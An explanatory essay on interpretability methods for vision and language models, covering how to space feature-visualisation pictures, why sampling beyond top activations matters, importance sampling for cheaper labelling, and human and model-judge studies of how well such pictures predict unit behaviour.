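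This last mixture also changes the other coordinates. In a row through μ, they stay at the average for the whole dataset, but here they take the average for patches at that level. If strong responses to a curve usually come with strong responses to an edge, the outer targets will include both. The pictures then show what patches at each level are like, rather than what the direction does alone. The outermost cells are also noisy because each contains only about 54 of a million patches.

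### Printing the density under the row

Whichever spacing is used, viewers cannot tell from the pictures alone how common each one is. Six images of equal size suggest six equally important cases, which is badly wrong for the evenly spaced row. The simplest remedy is to plot the distribution of the data along the same axis, directly beneath the pictures, and mark where each picture falls.

The vertical axis of that plot should be logarithmic. On an ordinary scale, if the peak of the Laplace distribution were 5 centimetres high, the curve at 8.22 would be about a hundredth of a millimetre high, and there would appear to be no data there. On a logarithmic scale, the same distribution forms two straight lines that meet at the peak, and a viewer can read off how quickly the patches become rare.

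Printing the share of patches in each gap also helps. For the even row, the shares from left to right are 0.013, 3.2, 93.5, 3.2 and 0.013 per cent, which shows that most of the data lie in the middle gap, where there is no picture. For a density-matched row, the shares are equal by design, so the coordinates are more useful because they show how little of the range the row covers.

The choice of spacing can then depend on the question. Even spacing shows how the picture changes as the coordinate moves through its range, while density matching shows what patches look like at each rank from low to high. For a small set of pictures that represents the data as closely as possible, the cube-root points are better, as long as the coordinate is a fair guide to what people see. A researcher who has room for 32 pictures could start with an evenly spaced row, check the density of the data along it,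 and add a few extra points in the middle, where the data is densest.

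## What do middle and low activations show that the maximum hides?

A researcher can take several photographs from each part of a unit's activation range and look for what they share, instead of making one picture for each grid point. Photographs from the middle and lower parts sometimes show a looser version of what activates the unit most, and sometimes something quite different.

### Early cases

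In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues sampled photographs from across the activation range of the curve unit 3b:379 and sorted them by hand. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. As activations weakened, more of them came from imperfect curves, edges and other things.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) searched several text collections for the sentences that most activated a given neuron in BERT, a language model. The top sentences from one collection often suggested a clear concept, but those from another suggested a different one. They looked only at top sentences, but the top sentences in a narrow collection may fall in the middle of the activation range for a broader one.

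*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, trained a sparse autoencoder on a small language model. It divided each feature's activation range into intervals and sampled text from each interval. For one feature, the text from the high intervals was almost all Arabic script, while the low intervals also included unrelated text.

### How much of a unit's effect comes from the top?

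Weak activations might not matter if they hardly change the network's output. To find out, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set the channels of ResNet-50 to zero one at a time. For each ImageNet validation image, they recorded how this changed the network's accuracy and its loss, a penalty for wrong or unsure answers. The impact of channel k on image x is

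I_k(x) = (ΔAcc − ΔL)/2

where ΔAcc is the accuracy that the channel adds and ΔL is the loss that it adds, each as a share of the network's total. They then ranked the images by the channel's average activation and calculated how much of the total impact came from the strongest share β:

TI_k(β) = Σ_{top β} |I_k(x)| / Σ_{all} |I_k(x)|

The table gives the average over all channels. Its last column gives the impact expected if each image's impact were proportional to its activation and the activations followed an exponential distribution. The fraction β of images with the strongest activations would then account for β(1 − ln β) of the total impact.

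| Images with the strongest activations | Measured share of the impact | Share in the exponential model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 0.27% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 31.4% | 33.0% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 84.7% |

MILAN, a method that describes a unit from the 15 images that activate it most strongly, therefore uses images that account for about a quarter of one per cent of the unit's impact. The share is small because strong activations are rare. An average image in the top 0.2 per cent has about 17 times the impact of an average image in the bottom half, but the bottom half contains 250 times as many images.

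The close match with the exponential model may be partly luck, because the layers differ. The strongest 10 per cent of images account for 12 per cent of the impact in the first layer and 39 per cent in the last block. Maxima are therefore a better guide to late layers than to early ones, but even in the last block the other 90 per cent of images account for most of the impact.

Two choices in the method affect these numbers. First, it adds up absolute values, so thousands of tiny changes can make a large total, whether they help or harm the prediction. Second, setting a channel to zero removes both its response to the particular image and its average output, which later layers may depend on. If each activation in the exponential model were replaced with the average instead, the share of the strongest 10 per cent would hardly change, at 31 per cent. But the share of the bottom half would rise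 from 15 to 47 per cent, because an unusually low activation would then count as a signal too.

### Different causes at different levels

To see what activates a channel at each level, Oikarinen and Weng also divided the range from zero to the channel's maximum into eight equal intervals and plotted the share of images in each interval that belonged to each class or group of classes. Channel 140 in the last block of ResNet-50 responded to birds at every level, but the kinds of bird differed between levels. Channel 136 responded strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, which methods that used only the top images missed.

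If a channel's activations followed an exponential distribution, the lowest of the eight intervals would hold about 76 per cent of the 50,000 images and the highest would hold two or three. A single photograph could then make up a third or a half of the chart's right-hand edge.

The left-hand edge needs a different check because about 12 per cent of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds. Dogs would make up about that share of any interval even if the channel didn't respond to them, so only a clearly larger share is evidence of a response. The impact measurements don't separate the snow images from the dog images, so they can't show whether such a response affects the network's decisions. One could test this by setting the channel to zero only on the dog images in the lower intervals and checking whether the network classifies them less accurately.

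To describe the whole range at once, Oikarinen and Weng write each unit as a weighted sum of concepts:

s(x) = w₁ P(concept 1 | x) + w₂ P(concept 2 | x) + …

Here s(x) is the predicted activation, and P is the probability that the image contains the concept. With a weight of 3 for snow and 1 for dogs, the predicted activation is 3 for a ski slope, 1 for a dog on a lawn and 4 for a dog in the snow. One of their explanations begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled.

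In one version of the method, SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, supplies the probabilities. A regression with a penalty on large weights picks out promising concepts, and a step-by-step search keeps at most ten of them. The regression uses every image in the training set, so it fits the lower activations as well as the highest ones.

The predictions for new images had an average correlation of 0.38 with the actual activations in the last block of ResNet-50, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, which names a unit from its 100 strongest images. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variance. When the predictions replaced the real activations inside the network, they preserved little of the channel's effect, scoring 0.07 on a scale where predicting the average scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

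Clustered Compositional Explanations, a method from 2023, divides a unit's activations into five groups by strength and gives each group its own logical formula. Oikarinen and Weng object that the result, with 15 concepts per unit, is hard to understand. However, separate formulas can show that a concept matters only at middle activations, which a weighted sum of concepts can't do.

### Which examples should explain a sparse autoencoder feature?

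A sparse autoencoder trained on a language model's activations can produce many thousands of features, too many for people to examine. Researchers therefore usually give a language model some passages that activate a feature and ask it to write a short explanation of the feature. A model then uses the explanation to predict the feature's activations on other passages.

The passages shown for a unit or direction can be only the strongest examples, or a random sample of the strongest 1,000. They can also be drawn in equal numbers from each decile of the non-zero activations, or combine the strongest examples with a few from each quartile. Sampling by decile spaces the examples according to how common each activation level is, as density-matched spacing does for generated pictures.

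Suppose a feature's non-zero activations follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The schemes would then cover these parts of the range:

| Examples | 100,000 activating passages | 1,000 activating passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ten strongest | above 9.2 | above 4.6 |
| Random draw from the top 1,000 | above 4.6 | the whole range |
| Equal numbers from ten deciles | nine-tenths below 2.3 | nine-tenths below 2.3 |
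| Ten strongest plus draws from four quartiles | ten above 9.2; three-quarters of the rest below 1.4 | ten above 4.6; three-quarters of the rest below 1.4 |

Examples drawn from a feature's top 1,000 activations show only strong responses if the feature is common but the whole range if it is rare, so explanations based on them aren't directly comparable across features. Sampling from each decile avoids this problem but includes few strong responses. Combining the strongest examples with samples from each quartile covers both ends of the range, but leaves a wide gap between them for a common feature.

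*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that explanations based on the strongest examples are short and specific but fail to capture the full distribution. Examples drawn at random cover more varied contexts, while examples drawn from each activation level can make explanations too broad. Using more examples raises the scores slightly, perhaps because the explanations become more general rather than more accurate.

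If a feature's weak activations have many causes, an accurate explanation of them has to be broad. But in the detection test that van der Ben and colleagues use, a model has to tell the ten strongest sequences from ten that don't activate the feature. An explanation that also covers the middle of the range scores no higher on this test, and it may score lower if it is broad enough to fit some of the inactive sequences.

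### The luck of the draw

Even among strong examples, the selection matters. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues published a test of how much a feature's scores depend on choices in the procedure. Five times for each feature, they drew ten sequences at random from the 100 strongest and had a language model write and score an explanation. In a separate test, they reworded the explanation three times without changing its meaning.

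They summarise the results with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

A value near 1 means each feature keeps roughly the same score. A value near 0 means scores for one feature differ about as much as scores for different features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The table gives the values for features of Pythia-160M, a small language model.

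| Score | What the scoring model does | New draw of examples | Reworded explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how strong the activations are | −0.02 | 0.86 |
| Detection | Separates activating from inactive sequences | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether marked words fit the explanation | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Purity | Judges which sequences contain the concept, to test whether strong activations are specific to it | −0.01 | 0.65 |

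The draw accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in simulation scores, while the choice between three autoencoder designs accounted for less than 7 per cent. These figures are approximate because the experiments didn't cover every combination of choices. The ten features that scored highest for simulation, detection or purity in one draw overlapped with the top ten from another about as little as two random lists would. Average scores can hide this because gains for some features cancel losses for others.

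Some of the instability between draws could come from a change in the test rather than in the explanation. Each draw produced a new explanation and a new set of scores, whereas the reworded explanations were all scored on the same test sequences. The experiment also used only the 100 strongest sequences, so it doesn't show whether explanations based on sequences from the middle of the activation range would be more or less stable.

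Many features activate so rarely in a sample that there is little distinction between their top and middle activations. Van der Ben and colleagues searched 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens (words or parts of words). Of the 258 Pythia features that activated at least once, only 143 did so in ten or more sequences. For the other 115, the "ten strongest" examples included every sequence that activated the feature, even weakly.

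*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) also points out that a score based on an explanation mixes the quality of the explanation with the interpretability of the feature. A low score may mean that the feature has no clear meaning, or that the explaining model described a clear feature poorly because it saw an unhelpful selection of examples.

### Fitting the top examples is only recall

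When people judge a description of a unit, they usually look at the unit's strongest images and say whether the description fits. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures recall (the share of active images that the description fits) but not precision (the share of images fitting the description that activate the unit). Active images alone aren't enough to estimate precision, because they leave out every image that fits the description but doesn't activate the unit.

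Suppose a unit is active on only 100 of 10,000 images. All 100 show dogs, and 80 of them show huskies.

| Description | Active images that fit | Inactive images that fit | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" | 100 of 100 | 3,900 of 9,900 | 100% | 2.5% | 0.12 |
| "Dog" | 100 of 100 | 900 of 9,900 | 100% | 10% | 0.30 |
| "Husky" | 80 of 100 | 20 of 9,900 | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |

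Using "husky" to predict the unit's behaviour would give the wrong answer for only 40 images, compared with 3,900 for "animal". But someone who saw only active images would prefer "animal" or "dog".

Top examples don't show a description's recall over the whole activation range either. For a channel such as 136, "snow" might fit every top image but miss all the dogs at lower activations.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore measure the correlation between the description and the activations over all images:

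ρ = (1/N) Σ [(aᵢ − μ_a)/σ_a] × [(cᵢ − μ_c)/σ_c]

Here N is the number of images, aᵢ is the activation on image i, cᵢ is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation. An image lowers the correlation if it contains the concept but leaves the unit inactive, or if it activates the unit without containing the concept.

### Importance sampling

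The activations take little computation, but someone has to label which images show the concept. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Beyond Top Activations* that having people label 50,000 images for one unit and one description would cost about $600. A small random sample costs less to label but may contain no example of the concept. If the concept appears in one image in 1,000, a random sample of 180 images misses it 84 per cent of the time.

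The same problem affects tests of sparse autoencoder features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on 0.01 per cent of tokens. About 90 per cent of random 1,000-token samples would contain no token that activates the feature, so the test would usually confirm neither meaning.

Importance sampling picks the informative images more often and then reduces their weight to compensate. Let p(x) be the probability of drawing image x in a plain random sample, q(x) the probability actually used, and h(x) the quantity to average. Then

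Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

so drawing images with probability q and multiplying each result by p/q gives the right average in the long run.

For example, a researcher wants to know what share of 1,000 images contain a violin, and a model that needs little compute picks out ten that probably contain one. The researcher makes half of all draws from these ten and half from the other 990.

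| Group | p for each image | q for each image | Weight p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 likely images | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 990 other images | 0.001 | 0.000505 | 1.98 |

If eight of the ten likely images and none of the others contain a violin, about 40 of 100 draws will contain one. The estimate is 40 × 0.02/100 = 0.008, which is correct. Without the weights, it would be 0.4.

The weights can also make a single study's estimate very inaccurate, even though the estimate is right on average over many repetitions. If the low-compute model had missed one violin and the researcher happened to draw it, that image alone would add 1.98/100, or about 0.02, to the estimate and more than triple it. If missed images made up an even smaller share of the draws, this error would be rarer but larger.

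### Choosing images for the correlation

For the correlation, h(x) is the product of the standardised activation and the standardised label. The estimate varies least if q is proportional to the size of this product:

q*(x) ∝ |ā(x) c̄(x)|

where the bars mark standardised values. For a concept present in one image in 1,000, a positive label has a standardised value of about 31.6 and a negative label −0.03. An image that contains the concept but leaves the unit one standard deviation below its average therefore has a product of size 31.6. One that lacks the concept but excites the unit to five standard deviations above its average has a product of size only 0.16. The rule thus favours images that fit the description, including those that leave the unit inactive, which a set of top examples never contains.

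The true labels are unknown before the study, so *Beyond Top Activations* uses SigLIP's guesses in their place and mixes in some plain random sampling:

q(x) = 0.8 q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 p(x)

The second term gives every image some chance of selection, even where SigLIP is wrong. It also keeps the weight p/q from exceeding 5, which limits the error that one overlooked image can cause. The same weights correct the estimates of the labels' average and standard deviation. The correlation is only approximately unbiased in a small sample because it divides by an estimated standard deviation.

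### Noisy labels and the cost of a study

The labels come from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. *Beyond Top Activations* puts their error rate at about 23 per cent. If one worker labelled all 50,000 images for a concept that only 50 contained, they would correctly mark the concept as present in about 38 of those 50 and wrongly mark it as present in about 11,500 others.

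Several people therefore rate each image, and Bayes' rule combines their answers with a prior probability that the concept is present. Suppose the prior is 5 per cent. If two of three raters say yes, their answers multiply the odds by 0.77/0.23, or 3.3, which gives a probability of 15 per cent. If all three say yes, the probability is 66 per cent. A majority vote would treat both cases as certain. The prior can also come from SigLIP. If that prior is 90 per cent, two yes votes out of three give a probability of 97 per cent.

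According to *Beyond Top Activations*, importance sampling reduces the number of images needed about 13-fold, and the Bayesian method reduces the ratings per image about threefold. With both methods, a study of 1,000 pairs of units and descriptions cost $2,160, with three people rating 180 images for each pair. Reaching similar accuracy with plain random samples and majority votes would cost about $90,000, and labelling every image for all the pairs would cost about $600,000. The estimate for a single pair could still be off by a fifth or more, so the results are more reliable for comparing averages.

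*Beyond Top Activations* compared five methods of describing units in ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Linear Explanations, limited to one concept per unit, had the highest average correlation. Two methods that use language models to write the descriptions did no better than simpler ones. The paper attributes this partly to their focus on strong activations, which made the descriptions too specific.

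This comparison is somewhat circular, because SigLIP helped to produce the Linear Explanations, choose the images and set the prior. In the 2025 version of the study, Oikarinen and colleagues also used the same prior for every image. This lowered the method's average for the transformer from 0.24 to 0.15, but the method still came first. In the 2026 data, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant with such a prior.

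The best averages in the study were only around 0.2. This partly reflects the limits of a yes-or-no concept. If a unit's activations are exponential and a concept picks out exactly the strongest share β of the images, the correlation is

ρ = −ln β × √(β/(1 − β))

For a concept as rare as a single ImageNet class, with β = 0.001, this gives a correlation of 0.22. If the concept picks out the strongest 10 per cent of images, it gives 0.77. A description can therefore be right about a unit's strongest images and still have a low correlation, because one rare concept can't account for how the activations vary over the other images.

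## Can people predict a unit's behaviour from these pictures?

Researchers can compare a written description of a unit directly with its activations, but the value of a picture depends on how a viewer interprets it. The usual test is to show people some pictures and ask them to predict how the unit will respond to new images.

### Picking the image that excites the unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people two photographs and asked which one strongly excited a channel of InceptionV1. The other excited it very little. To help them choose, people also saw nine images that excited the channel strongly and nine that hardly excited it. These reference images were either photographs or optimised images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

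In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with optimised images and 92 per cent with natural examples. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If people either know the answer or guess, an accuracy of p means they knew it in a fraction 2p − 1 of trials. That fraction is 64 per cent for optimised images and 84 per cent for natural examples.

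A second experiment with 23 people gave almost the same result for natural examples, 91 per cent, but only 72 per cent for optimised images. When people saw just one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, the figures fell to 73 per cent for natural examples and about 65 per cent for optimised images. This matters because many papers print a single optimised image per unit. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't, and people did only slightly better on channels chosen as easy to interpret than on random ones.

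The task favours natural examples, because the test photographs come from the same collection as the examples and share its accidental correlations. Someone who mistook the curve unit 3b:379 for a clock detector would often still choose correctly, because clocks are common among its top photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the point of an explanation is to show how units behave on natural images. That is reasonable for predicting responses to typical photographs, but it doesn't settle whether optimised images are better at showing what causes the response.

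### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people understood what causes a channel to activate. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a channel and covered part of each with a plain square 90 pixels wide. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other it was where it reduced the activation least. People had to choose the copy that still excited the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to a dog's eyes, for example, should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

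They tested 18 channels of InceptionV1, with 50 people for each kind of reference image. They also worked out how often simple rules would give the right answer without reference images.

| Reference images or rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| Optimised images | 67% |
| Natural examples, alone or mixed with optimised images, or blurred except for the most important area | 66–67% |
| No reference images | 60% |
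| Rule: choose the copy that hides less of the main object | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose square covers the plainer area | 63% |

Optimised images had no significant advantage over the other pictures, but all the pictures gave a small, statistically significant improvement over having none. The share of answers people knew rather than guessed rose from 20 per cent without pictures to 34 per cent with optimised images.

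The small gain doesn't seem to come from careless participants, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher. The task was hard partly because the two squares sometimes had similar effects on the activation, and people tended to do better when the effects differed more. A large square can also cover several features, so the test can't show whether someone knows exactly which feature matters. The experiment rules out a large causal advantage for optimised images with these channels and this recipe, but the margins of error still allow a true advantage of about five points.

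### Newer networks and a flaw in the choice task

Both experiments used InceptionV1, the network the 2017 recipe was developed for. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the choice between two photographs for nine networks, including ConvNeXt, two vision transformers and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. The study collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units.

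For every network, people scored higher with natural examples than with optimised images. Their scores with natural examples were always about 80 per cent, though slightly lower for the newest designs than for InceptionV1. With optimised images, scores tended to fall as the networks' classification accuracy rose. The ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples was an exception, as its optimised images helped people significantly more than those of the ordinary ResNet-50.

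Some of the decline may come from how the images were made rather than from the units. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but kept other choices that earlier researchers had made for InceptionV1. There was also no generally accepted way to make optimised images for vision transformers.

The high scores also depend on using photographs from the two ends of the activation range. Performance dropped sharply when the 2023 study used photographs with less extreme activations. People who can tell which photographs activate a unit most and least may therefore still know little about what activates it moderately.

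Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, also found that people can beat chance in this task without seeing what strongly activates a unit. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the exact middle of each unit's ranking, which give almost no information about what excites it. People still chose correctly in 60.0 per cent of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer. They could still look at the weakly activating images and rule out the photograph that resembled them.

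In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and the transformer 80. After subtracting the new baselines, the transformer leads with about 26 points to ResNet-50's 23, which Colin and colleagues describe as a reversal of the ranking. But ResNet-50 had less room to improve. Both networks gained about 57 per cent of the distance from baseline to a perfect score, so the safer conclusion is that the test doesn't show a difference between them. The same shortcut was available in the main experiments with InceptionV1 and in the trials that compared single units with dictionary directions.

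Colin and colleagues asked people to click where in a new photograph a feature would be active. They tested sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers. A score of 50 means the person clicked a spot with average activation, and 100 means they clicked the most active spot. The median score was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images, and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose models of similar size. The scale isn't quite even, because a random click averages 50 if half the image is below the average activation but only 30 if nine-tenths of it is.

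In a separate task, people described features in their own words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, although that model came last in the clicking task and people's descriptions of its features agreed least. Asking people how confident they are is therefore a poor substitute for testing their predictions.

This work also used a newer image prior, but it doesn't show how much that prior helped, because everyone saw a MACO picture together with nine natural examples and maps of where the feature was active in them. A fair test of MACO or a diffusion model would show one group only its pictures and another group only natural examples, as the studies of the 2017 recipe did.

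### A model in place of the viewer

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, made a different kind of picture and had a model judge it. They start from a photograph that activates a sparse autoencoder feature and change only that feature in the network's activations:

h′ = h + (γ − 1) z w

Here h is the activation vector of one patch, z is the feature's activation, and w is its decoder direction. Setting γ = 0 removes the feature's contribution, and γ = 2 doubles it. The researchers apply this edit to the patches where the feature is most active, pass the result through the network's last layer, and use a trained decoder to turn it back into an image. Two such reconstructions, one with the feature lowered and one with it raised, form a two-image row that runs through a real activation vector instead of the average.

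The reconstructions are meant to separate properties that usually occur together. In one example, the photographs that strongly activated a feature showed birds with pale tails, but many of the birds were also flying or displaying their tails. Raising the feature's activation in the reconstructions made the tail whiter, which suggested that the feature responded to colour rather than posture.

For each combination of dataset and network, Gu and colleagues tested 1,000 features with five pairs of new photographs per feature. The photographs in a pair had similar representations in the network but differed strongly in the feature's activation. GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, had to choose the photograph with the higher activation. The table gives its percentage accuracy with each kind of evidence for features of two networks, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. NABirds and CUB are collections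 of bird photographs.

| Dataset and network | Written description only | Top examples | Top examples and reconstructions | Top and bottom examples | Top and bottom examples and reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
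| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Adding bottom examples to top examples raised accuracy by an average of 5.0 percentage points. Adding reconstructions as well raised it by another 1.0. The gain from reconstructions appeared in seven of the eight comparisons. Reconstructions lowered accuracy for ImageNet features of DINOv3, by 3.3 points when the model had only top examples and by 0.7 when it also had bottom ones.

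The gain may be modest partly because the edits often failed. Gu and colleagues found that an edit moved the feature's response in the intended direction in only 64.4 per cent of cases. A reconstruction meant to show more of a feature may therefore show less of it, and the decoder may introduce other changes.

A model judge can stand in for people in testing whether one set of evidence contains more usable information than another. Each kind of evidence required 40,000 choices, which would be expensive to collect from people. But the scores don't show whether a person would notice the same clues or find the pictures understandable. A language model may pick up a faint similarity in texture that people overlook, or miss a shape that they see at once. Researchers could test how far the model can replace people by giving it the trials from the 2023 collection of human answers and comparing the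 results unit by unit.

### Do optimised images take the same route through the network?

Optimised images help less than photographs, possibly because the network processes them differently. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on InceptionV1. They picked ten classes at random and made ten optimised images for each class's output unit. They then compared the activations these images caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of the same class.

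Their measure was the rank correlation r, which is high if two images put a layer's activations in a similar order from weakest to strongest. They rescaled it using two comparisons between photographs:

similarity = (r_optimised − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_optimised compares optimised images with photographs of the same class, r_same compares photographs of the same class with each other, and r_different compares photographs of different classes. If these were 0.21, 0.30 and 0.20, the similarity would be 0.1. At a similarity of 1, an optimised image of a cat would resemble photographs of cats as closely as they resemble one another, and at 0 it would resemble them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

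The similarity was close to zero through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The unusual colours and textures of optimised images might explain the low values in early layers, but probably not those in later layers whose units respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images don't explain how the network processes natural input, and recommend using the images to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them.

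The conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence. The correlation compares activations position by position, so an image with a cat's eyes and fur scattered across it would score low even if it activated the same channels as a photograph. Photographs of one class often share a layout, with the object near the middle, which raises the standard for optimised images. Repeating the comparison with each channel's average over all positions would show how much of the difference comes from layout. The experiment also covers only output units and the 2017 recipe. Still, a method meant to show how a network handles photographs should pass this kind of check.

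Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone who controls a network can alter its optimised images almost at will while barely changing its behaviour on natural images.

### What the two extremes leave open

Better pictures might pass that check, but they would still show only what produces a unit's highest responses, or its highest and lowest. Geirhos and colleagues prove that this isn't enough to predict the unit's other responses without further knowledge of the unit.

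Suppose a viewer knows exactly which images give a unit f its lowest and highest activations, and what those activations are. The viewer uses this to predict f(x) for every other image x. Always predicting the value halfway between the extremes can never be wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

The theorem says that, for neural networks in general, no other way of interpreting the extremes can guarantee a smaller error.

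An image with a single pixel x between 0 and 1 is enough to see why. Consider two units:

f₁(x) = ReLU(2x − 1)

f₂(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x)

Two units can both output their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so pictures of those two inputs give a viewer the same information about each unit. The first unit stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises, while the second rises to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5 their outputs are 0 and 1, so any prediction made from the pictures is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The viewer can't tell whether a unit's activation at that point is closer to its minimum or its maximum.

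Knowing that a unit never decreases as x grows wouldn't help, because that is true of both units. Even knowing that a unit is linear may not be enough if the image has more than one pixel. With two pixels between 0 and 1, the units x₁ and 1 − x₂ both output 0 at (0, 1) and 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first outputs 1 and the second 0. This failure depends on limiting each pixel's range. If the search instead fixes the image's length, as Erhan and colleagues did, the optimised image of a linear unit is a scaled copy of its weights, from which the viewer can work out every other response.

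Geirhos and colleagues point out that the argument also applies to several maxima and to the strongest natural examples. Top photographs therefore don't guarantee correct predictions of a unit's behaviour either, even though people did well with them.

The proof concerns the worst case. It shows that for every unit a viewer interprets correctly, a misleading unit can exist, but it does not show how often training produces misleading units. An accuracy of 82 per cent is consistent with the proof, because the channels in that experiment may happen to behave as people expect. However, the counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn.

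If simpler units are safer to interpret, people should also find them easier to interpret. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues started from strongly activating photographs, optimised them further, and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. Across 84 InceptionV1 units, people tended to find units easier to interpret when the gradient changed direction less in the first steps (rank correlation −0.36). The correlation was weaker over the whole optimisation and not significant for a second measure of straightness, so they treat the result as preliminary.

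### Can a row of pictures fill the gap?

A row gives the viewer several images and their activations instead of two, but the extra images alone don't rule out the proof's conclusion. Two units can have the same activations on all 32 images in a row and still differ by their full range on an image between two of them, because nothing prevents a sudden peak there.

What could prevent it is a limit on how fast the activation can change. A unit is Lipschitz with constant L if

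|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L ‖x − y‖

for every two images x and y. Suppose that two neighbouring pictures are a distance g apart and have activations a and b. Between them, the activation can change by at most Lg in total. It needs |a − b| of that to get from one value to the other, and it can spend the rest on a detour, half on the way out and half on the way back. On the straight path between the pictures, the best possible prediction can therefore be wrong by up to

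(Lg − |a − b|) / 2

as long as the detour stays within the unit's range.

With only the extremes, g is the distance D between the two images, and |a − b| is the whole range R. Once LD is at least 2R, the error can be as large as R/2, the same as for the halfway guess. So the extremes are uninformative in the worst case if the steepest possible slope, L, is at least twice the average slope between them, R/D. This matches the condition that Geirhos and colleagues derive for Lipschitz functions.

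More points shrink g. With m pictures at equal distances along a straight path, the error is at most LD/(2(m − 1)). If the steepest possible slope is ten times the average, the guarantees are:

| Number of pictures | Largest possible error, as a share of the range |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 12 | 45% |
| 32 | 16% |
| 51 | 10% |

In this case, six pictures give no better guarantee than the extremes alone, but 32 give a useful bound. The guarantee depends on the widest gap between neighbouring pictures, so even spacing is best for a fixed number of pictures. A density-matched row that includes its ends gives a weak guarantee, because in the Laplace example a single gap covers nearly half the range.

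So a row of pictures can fall outside the proof, but only along the path it samples and only if the viewer knows L. The viewer can't work out L from the pictures. The steepest change between two neighbouring pictures shows that L is at least that large, but a steeper change may occur between pictures, where the row has no samples.

Most new images also lie far from the path. If one dimension needs 12 grid points, two need 144 and ten need about 62 billion. A colour photograph has some 150,000 values. Smoothness can justify guesses about the pictures between grid points along a row, but it gives little basis for guessing about an arbitrary photograph.

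Measuring distance in activation space solves one of these problems. The coordinate along a direction of length 1 can't change faster than the activation vector, so L is exactly 1. But in a layer with 512 independent Laplace coordinates, a typical patch lies about 32 from the average, while the whole row is 27.4 long. The patch could therefore have any coordinate in the row without violating the bound. The bound may be tighter in a real layer, but a viewer who sees only pictures can't measure the distance.

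L must be large for ordinary networks when distance is measured in pixels, because adversarial examples change a network's output through alterations too small to notice. Training against such examples should make a network smoother and its pictures a better guide to how its units respond to nearby images. The improved results for the robust ResNet-50 in 2023 fit this expectation, but one network isn't enough to confirm it, and its optimised images may also have been easier to read for other reasons.

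Nobody in the ordering test had to predict the response to a new image, so the test doesn't show whether rows help people in practice. Researchers could test prediction by giving people a row and a new patch, asking them to place the patch between two of the pictures, and comparing the chosen position with the patch's actual coordinate. The test could include patches from the middle of the range.
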